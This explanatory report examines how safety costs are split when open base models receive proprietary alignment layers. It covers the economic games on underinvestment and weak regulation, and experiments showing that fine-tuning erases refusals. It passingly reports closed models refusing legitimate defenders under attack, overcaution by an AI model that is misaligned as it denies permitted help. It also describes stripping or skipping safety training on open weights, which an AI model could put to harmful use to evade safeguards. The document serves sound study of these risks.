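# Who carries the safety burden when base models are open and alignment layers are proprietary

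## How a model is split between an open base and a closed alignment layer

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model, even if the training data and code are not public. In a growing number of products, one organisation publishes a general-purpose model and a company adds further training that it keeps secret.

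Combining an open base with a closed alignment layer matters for safety because developers give a model most of its knowledge first and train it to refuse dangerous requests later. The safety work can then be done out of public view by a different organization from the one that built the base. Someone might remove that work, the companies involved might pay for too little of it, or the public might credit it to the wrong company. How serious each risk is depends on where the model is split.

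### From raw text to a finished product

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing. The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the process in unusual detail. The largest of the team's six models has 375 billion parameters, or individual weights. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, which took most of the computing. A second stage, called mid-training, added 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material: long documents, worked reasoning, code, and records of software agents carrying out tasks.

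Post-training covers everything that turns this base into a usable product. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checking program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged them into one model in a few minutes. A last round of fine-tuning used about 330 billion tokens, about two percent of the amount used in earlier training.

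*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives a rough split of the costs of training a 32-billion-parameter model. Training took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics chips, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent for that time. Pretraining and mid-training took 47 of those days, and post-training took the other nine, including repeated trial runs to find good settings. Post-training's share grew after the first release, when the institute ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, equal to between four and five days on the whole cluster.

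Almost all of this is training for skill. Safety training uses the same methods on different examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests that sound alarming paired with helpful answers. The computing can be very cheap. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests whether developers should start safety training earlier, at the mid-training stage. One of its fine-tuning runs, on a 4-billion-parameter model, took about an hour and a half to make three passes over 9,000 examples, a mix of safety and general material. These are laboratory figures for a small model, and they leave out the staff who write the examples and test the model by attacking it, who may well cost more than the computing.

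The "alignment layer" is the part of post-training, along with the surrounding safeguards, that makes a model's behaviour acceptable. The term is a little misleading because safety training changes the same weights as training for skill, so there is usually no separate file or module. The K2-Horizon team's outline of its development process has no separate stage for safety training; safety appears as a check at the end. For that check, the team ran 88 sets of chat prompts and 311 agent tasks. The largest model averaged 0.976 out of 1 on refusing plainly harmful requests, but it wrongly declined about half of the hardest harmless ones. The team attributes the main weaknesses to the training recipe as a whole because they appeared at every model size.

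External safeguards are the exception. These filters, monitors and permission checks run outside the weights, so an operator can add, adjust or switch them off without retraining anything. They add to the cost of every request and are part of what a customer buys. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that its capability scores for two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, describe "deployed systems with fallbacks", meaning that a second model may answer some requests. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo, writes more generally in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that a current AI product is a mix of weights, tools and the software that joins them, and that the weights determine only some of what it can do.

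### Who can see and change each part

Only a few developers publish their whole training process. The K2-Horizon release includes 380 intermediate versions of its six models along with the training data, logs and code, so an outsider can inspect any stage and restart training from it. In August 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. With most open models, an outsider can freely change the final weights but cannot see how the developer produced them or what safety training it used.

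Developers often don't release even the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open model that competes with theirs, has no published base. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that the number of open developers who release one keeps falling, and that the training that turns a base into a capable agent is becoming as opaque as large-scale pretraining. Companies that build on "open bases" in late 2026 therefore often start from a model that has already been post-trained, perhaps partly for safety.

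Closed models limit what researchers can study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether post-training makes models invent more references. Its main tests had to use open models, because a closed model, which outsiders can reach only by sending requests to the company's servers, comes with no earlier version for comparison. The study could follow Meta's Llama 3.1 from the published base through each step of training that the Allen Institute added. Outsiders cannot do the same for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Only the operator of a hosted service can see or change its external safeguards.

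### Open core, in three arrangements

Open core is a business strategy in which a company gives away a central component and sells proprietary additions to it. Software firms used it long before AI companies did. For language models, the term covers at least three arrangements, which differ in where safety work is done.

In the simplest arrangement, a single company publishes one model and sells another that is closed, as Meta does now. In October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), but kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). A month before the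 October release, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether its weights would follow (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

Meta only loosely fits the pattern of an open base with a closed alignment layer. Muse Spark Open is a finished, post-trained model, and neither Kitson nor Meta describes Wonder as extra training on the same base. What Meta holds back looks more like a better model than a missing layer. The open part of a split also doesn't necessarily get less safety work. Meta says it gave the open version additional safety training because open weights carry their own considerations. A company can put filters around a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, any protection it wants to guarantee at release has to be in them.

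In other cases, one company publishes a model and another adds closed training. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and says its own training used about three quarters of the total computing. That reverses the proportions of Olmo 3, partly because Cursor did more than fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company first continued pretraining the model on code. The practice was still spreading in the second half of 2026. Interconnects describes a surge of companies fine-tuning open models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5 for their own agents, often through rented training services.

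In the remaining arrangement, a company publishes a model that already has safety training but keeps the filters and monitors it runs around its own service. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example. When Willison (2026) wrote about the model in July, the marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers offering it, most at Moonshot's own price. They all start from the same weights, so any refusals Moonshot trained in are there by default, but each provider decides which filters to run, if any. Muse Spark Open is available from third-party hosts in the same way. Meta's announcement lists the weights, some code for running them quickly and an adapter for Apple computers. It mentions no filter and does not describe the ones Meta uses on its own products.

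### Why publishers give models away

Training a strong model is expensive, and most publishers of open models earn little from them directly. Even so, the best open models are close to the frontier. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Amazon's inclusion is surprising because the head of its cloud business said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," a remark quoted in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* by the analyst firm RedMonk.

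RedMonk's own view is that open weights are "a tactic, not a business model", and that the money comes from somewhere else. For the main publishers the sources look roughly like this:

| Publisher | Recent open model | Main sources of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Chips |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Advertising; agreements with large hosting firms |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Advertising and cloud computing |
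| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-Max | Cloud computing; Chinese state support |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Paid access and subscriptions; investors; Chinese state support |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Coding subscriptions; Chinese state support |
| IBM | Granite | Consulting and software |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Services |

Nvidia has the most straightforward motive, because it sells chips and every company that trains or runs its own model needs them. Interconnects puts Nvidia's reported spending on open models at $26 billion. Meta's motive is closer to undercutting competitors. Interconnects argues that a strong free model would slow revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models, whereas Meta earns its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg gave other reasons, which may also be true, in an August essay summarised by Fortune (2026). He argued that a handful of companies should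 not control powerful AI, and that American open models are needed to answer Chinese ones.

Laboratories without a large business behind them gain users first and hope for income later. One good release can attract users without a sales force. Alibaba's Qwen is the extreme case. Constellation Research quotes a count by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, of 151,448 models that others have derived from Qwen. Some users become paying customers, since many people would rather buy a cheap subscription than run a huge model themselves. Moonshot can keep selling access to a model that its competitors also host, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

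Open models account for 20 percent of usage but only 4 percent of revenue, according to a Mozilla finding cited in Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Publishers have begun to respond to this gap through their licences. The Kimi K3 licence requires a company that sells the model as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million a year, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Companies that run K3 internally still pay nothing, according to the technology blog Interconnected. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists similar revenue thresholds for Muse Spark Open and MiniMax M3.

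Publishers also change their minds quickly. In *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, from spring 2026, the investment firm Heavybit described Meta as retreating from open models and feared that in the United States "increasingly no one" would pay for them. By the end of October, Meta had published Muse Spark Open, and in Europe Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A builder who relies on a free base has no assurance that the next version will be free.

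### Why builders start from someone else's model

The first attraction for the builder is lower cost. Heavybit, writing about coding tools, argues that a company that trains from scratch pays to teach a model basic reasoning all over again, while one that rents a leading closed model pays for abilities in physics or biology that its product will never use. In its view, starting from an open model lets the company use its computing for the narrow task its customers care about, training on records of how they work. Fortune (2026), writing about business customers, also cites lower prices, along with more assurance that a supplier will not train a competing product on the company's data. It reports figures from the payments company Ramp showing that 6.1 percent of businesses that pay for AI were paying for platforms that serve open models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January.

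Builders also have good reason to keep their additions secret. Every competitor can use the same base, so the further training sets a product apart. That training is also fairly easy to hide. A rival can collect a model's answers and train on them, but Interconnects observes that much of the value now lies in the simulated environments and tasks used for reinforcement learning, which never appear in the answers. Any safety training is part of the same private pipeline, so a company can conceal it without intending to, just by protecting its commercial methods.

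In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 percent named infrastructure or computing costs as a difficulty with open models, and 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance. Sellers of closed models usually handle these matters for their customers, but a company that builds on open weights has to handle them itself or find a host that will.

### Removing a layer and starting without one

A secret alignment layer is secure in one sense, because users cannot remove it from a model that runs on a company's servers. Someone who wants a coding assistant on those servers to help write malware can only send it text and read the reply. Clever wording, called a jailbreak, may get past a refusal in a given conversation. But the user cannot retrain the weights or turn off the filters, and the next user meets the same safeguards.

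Keeping the alignment layer secret protects the builder's own service, but it doesn't limit what other people can do with the open base. Someone can download the base and train it to follow instructions without including any refusals. They don't have to remove the builder's layer, because the base never had it. The fine-tuning run in *Safety Mid-Training* gives a sense of how little computing this takes for a small model, though a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, requires far more hardware and skill.

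Defenders use this route too. RedMonk recounts that Hugging Face, while under attack, asked leading closed models for help, but they refused because their safeguards did not account for legitimate defenders. The company used GLM, an open model, instead.

A published model that already includes safety training is a different case. Anyone can retrain its weights, and whether the safety behaviour survives has to be tested. This case is becoming more important as fewer developers release true base models. When only finished models are open, someone who wants a model without refusals has to remove the refusal behaviour instead of starting from a base model.

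### Three separate questions

People often raise the worries about removal, money and credit together, but one can exist without the others. For example, a company could spend heavily on safety training that an outsider can undo in an afternoon, or another could run filters that no user can switch off but that hardly anyone has tested.

Whether the safety work can be removed is a technical question of how much money, data and skill it takes to get a capable model without it. Evidence against the worry that it can be removed would have to show both that published models keep refusing after determined attempts to retrain them and that most people lack the means to build a usable model from an open base. A builder's secrecy about its alignment layer is not evidence either way, because it doesn't change the base.

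Judging whether safety is underfunded requires comparing current spending with what a single company would spend if it owned both the base model and the alignment layer. Underfunding is plausible because the publisher earns little from other people's products, and the builder may assume that the publisher has already done the work. But the figure of 4 percent of revenue does not directly measure safety budgets. The worry would be weaker if builders on open models spent as much on safety, relative to the size of their products, as companies that do everything themselves, or if publishers spent more because they knew strangers would use their weights. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open is slight evidence against underfunding, though Meta's announcement gives no figure for it.

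The last question is whether people misattribute a product's safety, crediting or blaming the wrong company for how it behaves. An assistant's politeness and caution may come from the company that built it or from the base model. Misattribution would be much less of a concern if published documents named the base model and recorded who had tested what, and if customers and regulators assigned responsibility accordingly. To check such a record, an outsider would need to compare the base model with the shipped one, but can usually download only the base model.

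## Economic models of who pays for safety

To study whether splitting a model between two companies leaves its safety underfunded, economists use games, which are mathematical models in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. They cannot answer this from spending records alone, because nobody can observe what a single owner would have spent. The games' conclusions depend on their assumptions, especially about who earns money from safety and who bears the cost of accidents.

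### A game between two developers

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a game between an upstream developer, which trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream developer, which adapts it for a product. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The upstream developer raises it to b0, and the downstream developer then raises it to b1. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r times b1. The upstream developer receives a share d of that revenue and the downstream developer keeps the rest.

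Each developer pays for its own improvements. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so twice the improvement costs four times as much. The numbers c0 and c1 set how expensive safety work is for each of them:

- Upstream profit = d·r·b1 − c0·b0²
- Downstream profit = (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

The downstream developer moves last, so the analysis starts with its choice. Each unit of safety it adds earns it (1 − d)·r, but each unit costs more than the one before. It stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns, after adding (1 − d)·r/(2·c1). That amount doesn't depend on b0, so the upstream developer can expect each unit it contributes to add a full unit to the final product's safety. By the same reasoning, the upstream developer stops at b0 = d·r/(2·c0).

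For illustration, suppose r = 2, both cost factors are 1, and the developers split the revenue equally, so d = 0.5. The upstream developer raises safety to 0.5, and the downstream developer adds another 0.5, bringing it to 1.0. Revenue is 2.0, and each developer spends 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.75. A single owner would keep all the revenue from each improvement, so it would do twice as much at each stage. Safety would reach 2.0, and total profit would be 2.0 instead of 1.5.

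Both developers would gain if they could commit to a deal in which the upstream developer raises safety to 1.0 and the downstream developer adds another 1.0. But once the upstream developer has done its part, the downstream developer earns 1.25 if it adds only 0.5, and 1.0 if it adds the full amount. The upstream developer can foresee this, so it doesn't make the larger investment. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

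### How a weak rule can lower safety

Suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9 and holds only the downstream developer responsible. Without the rule, the product would have reached 1.0. If the upstream developer had done no safety work, it would have reached only 0.5 and revenue would have shrunk. With the rule, the upstream developer can skip safety work, and the downstream developer has to bring the product up to 0.9 by itself. Safety then falls from 1.0 to 0.9. If the revenue split stays the same, the upstream developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while the downstream developer's falls from 0.75 to 0.09, which is just enough to keep it in the market.

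Laufer and colleagues call this regulatory backfiring. In the example, any floor (a minimum safety level) between 0.75 and 1.0 backfires if it applies only to the downstream developer. A floor above 1.0 raises safety, but the upstream developer contributes only enough to stop the downstream developer from giving up. If the floor is 1.5, for instance, the upstream developer contributes about 0.28 and the downstream developer makes no profit.

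The paper proves that in every game of this kind where both developers receive part of the revenue, some weak floor will backfire. The effect can be tiny. In the paper's example, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the developers can renegotiate their revenue split once they know the rule. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the upstream developer's share is small, because that developer was contributing less to begin with.

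The paper's remedy is to set floors for both developers. In the worked example, the regulator could require the upstream developer to reach 1.0 and the finished product to reach 2.0. Neither developer could then leave the safety work to the other, and each would make a profit of 1.0, more than it made with no rule.

| Rule | Upstream contribution | Downstream contribution | Final safety | Combined profit |
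| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| Floor of 0.9 on downstream only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Floors of 1.0 on upstream and 2.0 on downstream | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

More generally, the paper proves that floors slightly above what each developer would have done anyway leave both better off, whatever the split. The regulator enforces a promise that the developers wanted to make but couldn't rely on. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

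They also simulated 49,686 games in which developers choose performance as well as safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the downstream developer again backfired, while floors that applied about equally to both developers could benefit both. In a further set of simulations, improving performance and safety together cost more than improving each separately. When the regulator set a floor only for the downstream developer, the upstream developer worked on performance alone and left the required safety work to the downstream developer. That division of labour closely resembles an open base with a closed alignment layer, although here it arises because the floor applies to only one developer and involves no secrecy.

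Safety floors for both developers would be harder to apply in practice than in the game, where the regulator measures safety exactly and enforces every floor perfectly. A base model that doesn't yet follow instructions or refuse requests is especially hard to score for safety.

### When the base is free

Laufer and colleagues' formulas also cover a base model that earns its publisher nothing, though they don't work through that case. Setting d to zero removes the upstream developer's reason to spend anything, so b0 is zero. The downstream developer keeps all the revenue and doubles its contribution from 0.5 to 1.0. If the two developers' costs are equal, final safety stays at 1.0.

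In this model, giving the base model away shifts safety work to the downstream developer without changing the total level of safety. Reaching that level costs 1.0 instead of 0.5, because one developer has to make all the improvements, including the later ones, which cost more.

Total safety depends on the revenue split when one developer can do safety work more cheaply than the other. If the upstream developer's costs are half the downstream developer's (c0 = 0.5), an equal split leads the upstream developer to contribute 1.0 and the downstream developer 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If the upstream developer gives the base away, the total falls to 1.0. If its costs are twice the downstream developer's, giving the base away raises the total from 0.75 to 1.0.

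The harm from a free base model depends on how much of the safety work its developer could do more cheaply than the companies that build on it. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is probably cheaper for the developer, who can do it once for everyone who uses the model. Teaching a medical assistant when to send a patient to a doctor is probably cheaper for the company that builds the assistant and knows its users.

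Publishers of open models usually hope to earn something indirectly, and this changes the calculation. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, represent the return from an open model as a gain in reputation that grows with the quality of the finished product. Applying the same idea to safety, suppose that each unit of final safety brings the publisher 0.5 in indirect revenue, in addition to what the downstream developer earns:

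| Arrangement | Equal costs | Upstream costs halved | Upstream costs doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal revenue split | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Free base, no indirect revenue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Free base, 0.5 of indirect revenue per unit of safety | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

If upstream costs are halved, a modest indirect return brings safety back to 1.5. The publisher's incentive depends on how much its income rises when the model becomes safer, not on its total income. A chip maker could earn billions from the spread of open models and still have little reason to make them safer if customers would buy the same number of chips either way.

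Different kinds of indirect revenue create different incentives for safety work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges companies to host and run them. Customers who worry about accidents may prefer a safer hosted model, so this income could give Alibaba a reason to invest in safety. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes upstream developers that sell customers the computing for fine-tuning. That income might give developers a reason to leave some problems unsolved, because customers with more to fix need more computing.

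A safety floor imposed only on the downstream developer can backfire if the publisher responds by cutting its own safety spending. A publisher that earns nothing, even indirectly, has no such spending to cut, so the effect arises only when the publisher has some revenue. In the case with indirect revenue and halved upstream costs, a floor of 1.4 on the downstream developer alone would lead the publisher to stop its safety work and let its partner meet the floor, reducing safety from 1.5 to 1.4.

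### Competing firms and negotiated fees

Upstream developers often supply many competing companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this as a game. An upstream provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates an access fee separately with each downstream firm. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use the same model in their chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

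In this game, safety lowers the cost of accidents, which only the downstream firms bear, but doesn't directly raise revenue. More safety training reduces the accident rate, but each additional example helps less than the one before. The provider's training benefits every firm, though its examples are less useful for a particular firm's task than that firm's own data.

Each firm has a target for total safety and does whatever the provider has left undone. If the provider does somewhat more, the firms do correspondingly less, and total safety doesn't change. The provider's work still saves the firms money, and the provider can recover some of that saving through higher fees. Safety rises above the firms' target only if the provider invests so much that the firms stop adding anything.

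The provider may still invest too little, because it pays for its safety work before it negotiates the fees, which split the resulting savings according to bargaining power. If the provider captures half of the savings under a subscription fee, and four times as much of its data is only twice as useful to the firms, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. This result holds while the firms are still doing some of their own training. The firms would be willing to pay together for more safety work, but each negotiates alone and would prefer that the others pay.

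Such underinvestment doesn't always make the product less safe. If the firms would top up the provider's work at either level of investment, they reach the same safety target, but at a higher total cost. The product is less safe when the provider could have exceeded that target and didn't.

Competition pushes the firms in the other direction. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry, since they have only moved from one firm to another. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. With five firms, fairly similar products and plausible-looking values for the other parameters, the formulas give a safety target about 50 percent above the level that is best for the industry.

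With the same numbers, the firms' target is still slightly below the level that maximises combined profits and consumer benefits. Stronger competition can also reduce safety by cutting the profits that pay for it. But a provider has more to gain from improving a model when many firms use it, because it can collect a fee from each of them.

### Why the two models disagree about regulation

A minimum safety level never lowers safety in Tsoy's game. If the floor is below the level the firms would have chosen anyway, nothing changes. If it is higher, the firms do more and the provider does at least as much as before. A floor on the provider's work doesn't reduce total safety either. But very strict floors can make the model unprofitable, in which case firms may not adopt it or the provider may leave the market.

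Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to the simple costs in Laufer and colleagues' game and to its lack of downstream competition and direct bargaining. Their game does include bargaining, but it happens before anyone invests, so the upstream developer receives a fixed percentage of revenue even if its partner does all the safety work. In Tsoy's game, the fee is set after the provider invests and reflects how much that investment saved the firm. A provider that cuts its safety work can't charge as much, so it can't profit from the rule in the same way.

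Whether a weak rule would backfire in practice may therefore depend on the contract. A licence that gives the upstream developer a fixed percentage of sales resembles the game in which rules backfire, while a fee that falls when the model needs more work resembles Tsoy's game. A free model involves neither kind of payment, unless its publisher benefits from the product's reputation however little the publisher contributed.

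Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. New liability gives the provider and the firms together more reason to prevent accidents, but leaves them less profit to pay for prevention. The first effect is larger when safety work can prevent most of the costs. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, investment and profits don't change. The provider charges higher fees to cover its added risk, and the firms can afford them because their own risk has fallen.

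That result depends on the publisher charging a fee. Someone who publishes weights for free has no price to raise and no contract in which to ask downstream firms for more safety work. Shifting liability to such a publisher might encourage it to do more safety training, or might discourage it from publishing the model.

In Tsoy's analysis, if open-weight models are only an alternative that firms could switch to, they strengthen the firms' negotiating position, which lowers fees but doesn't change investment in safety. If firms build on an open model, they have to do all the additional safety work themselves, and total safety is generally lower because no provider is investing on behalf of everyone. This assumes that the publisher adds no safety training beyond a basic level. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, so the assumption is too pessimistic for at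 least some open models.

### Rules about openness

Governments can also influence how safety costs are split by rewarding companies that publish their models or penalising those that don't. Qiu and colleagues study a regulator that defines how open a model must be to count as open source and penalises models that fall short. The upstream developer chooses how open to make its model. A more open model is cheaper for others to adapt but brings in less direct revenue.

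The effect of a rule requiring openness depends on how good the base model is. When the model is weak, the upstream developer needs others to improve it, and a suitable rule can make both the upstream and downstream developers better off. When the model is stronger, a rule can still make it more open, but the downstream developer gains at the upstream developer's expense. If the penalty is too low relative to the requirement, the upstream developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so nobody benefits. If both are too high, it doesn't release the model at all.

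Xu and colleagues find another way an openness rule can go wrong. In their game, a company that builds on one model learns how to adapt it more cheaply, which makes switching to a rival less attractive. The upstream developer may therefore charge a low fee at first to keep the customer later. If the law requires full openness, a rival's model becomes so easy to adopt that the upstream developer expects to lose the customer anyway, and it charges a high fee while it still has the customer. The customer may then adapt the model less, even though the model is more open.

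This "openness trap" appears only under certain conditions. A mandate helps if the developer was already charging a high fee while restricting openness, and the trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with a rival's model. Subsidies can have similar side effects. In one part of the analysis, a subsidy for using the model leads the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

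Neither game measures whether openness makes a model safer. Qiu and colleagues count managing the risks of an open release as a cost to the publisher, but leave harm to society out of their results. In Xu and colleagues' game, the downstream developer's effort improves the product's quality. If that effort includes safety training, a rule that makes adaptation less worthwhile could also reduce safety, but they don't test this.

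### Safety that customers don't pay for

Players in these games spend on safety only because they hope to raise revenue or reduce losses. That assumption is reasonable for a travel chatbot, whose customers notice bad advice. It is less reasonable for refusing to help with a cyberattack, because a refusal mainly benefits the people who would have been attacked, and they aren't customers. The person who made the request might even prefer a model that agreed.

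Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose the worked example again has equal costs and an equal revenue split, but each unit of safety also prevents harm worth 2.0 to people outside the deal. The developers' profits don't change, so they still choose a safety level of 1.0, and a single owner would still choose 2.0. But the best level for everyone, including the outsiders, is now 4.0.

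The split between companies explains only the gap between 1.0 and 2.0. Merging the two developers, or giving them a perfect contract, would close that gap but leave the larger one. An integrated company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has the same problem with harm to outsiders. If customers pay nothing extra for a particular kind of safety, r is zero for that work, and neither the separate developers nor the single owner does any of it, although the best level for everyone is 2.0.

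Other economic work reaches the same conclusion with different models. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies spend too little on checking the work of AI systems whenever they bear only part of the losses from mistakes. The shortfall is worse because one company's checking also produces tools and knowledge that others can use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to AI supply chains. When several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that doesn't stand to lose from an accident is likely to do too little.

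The worked example shows why it can matter which party pays for harm to outsiders. If the downstream developer pays for all of it, that developer now contributes 1.5 and the upstream developer still contributes 0.5, so safety reaches 2.0 at a cost of 2.5. If they split the payment equally, each contributes 1.0, which achieves the same safety at a cost of 2.0. If upstream safety work costs half as much, splitting the payment equally also raises safety, from 2.5 to 3.0. These results depend on the revenue split staying fixed. In Tsoy's game, the fee would adjust and the division of payment wouldn't matter.

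Even if companies had to pay heavily for harm, they would have little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times their value or a hundred times, because they can't lose more than they own. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy also assumes that the penalty for skipping the additional safety training isn't severe. The fairly reassuring results about competition are therefore little evidence about a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

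*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes both harm to outsiders and the permanent loss of control that comes from publishing weights. Its model assumes that a private laboratory cares about its profit and only a fraction of the harm. The paper compares hosted access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from open weights, but casual users may not bother.

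Safeguards that some people can remove may therefore still be worth having. Commey's illustrative baseline assumes that they prevent 62 percent of casual misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13 percent less effective. With these values, open weights score −1.11 for social welfare with safeguards and −1.96 with minimal restrictions, where a higher number is better. Early access for defenders scores −1.07, slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Commey chose the values for illustration, so the scores can't settle which policy is best in practice. They do show that an open publisher's safety work could benefit society even when it is easy to undo, though most of that benefit would go to people who never pay the publisher.

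The game by Laufer and colleagues also assumes that the downstream developer can add safety but can't reduce it, so the finished product keeps everything the upstream developer contributed. This assumption matters for an open base. If further training instead destroyed half of the upstream contribution, the upstream developer would have less reason to invest. With an equal revenue split and equal costs, it would cut its contribution from 0.5 to 0.25, and only half of that would survive. Final safety would fall from 1.0 to about 0.63, even though the downstream developer would do as much as before.

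## Experiments on whether safety survives further training

Downstream developers can reduce a language model's safety as well as add to it. Experiments since 2023 show that further training on harmless data can make a model answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the model's refusals, depending on the model and how the developer trains it. Developers can often repair the damage with little effort. Only the upstream developer can add some protection much earlier, by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

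Most of these experiments start from a finished open model that already refuses harmful requests, as do many companies that build on open models. A raw base model has few refusals for further training to remove, and a company that starts from one has to do its own safety training.

### Losing refusals by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The team took two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, and fine-tuned them on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with suitable answers. Each model went through the data once, and for Llama the team used Meta's recommended settings. Before and after fine-tuning, the team sent each model 330 requests that broke the companies' usage policies, and GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for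 harmfulness.

After training on Alpaca, the share of replies that got the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Training on Dolly did slightly less damage. Refusals weakened more in some areas, including malware and fraud, than in others. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss worse, so a careless developer could weaken a model's safety more than a careful one using the same data. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to about a fifth of the requests still got the worst score.

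Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high school students whose developer trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions. The developer means no harm and nothing in its training data looks suspicious, so it may not find out that further training has weakened the model's safety until a student gets a harmful answer.

Newer models can lose their refusals even faster. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 Alpaca examples, in five passes that updated the weights about 25 times. They measured the share of harmful requests that each model answered, again with an AI model as the judge, and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The results depend heavily on whether training changes all the weights or uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less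 computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
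| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
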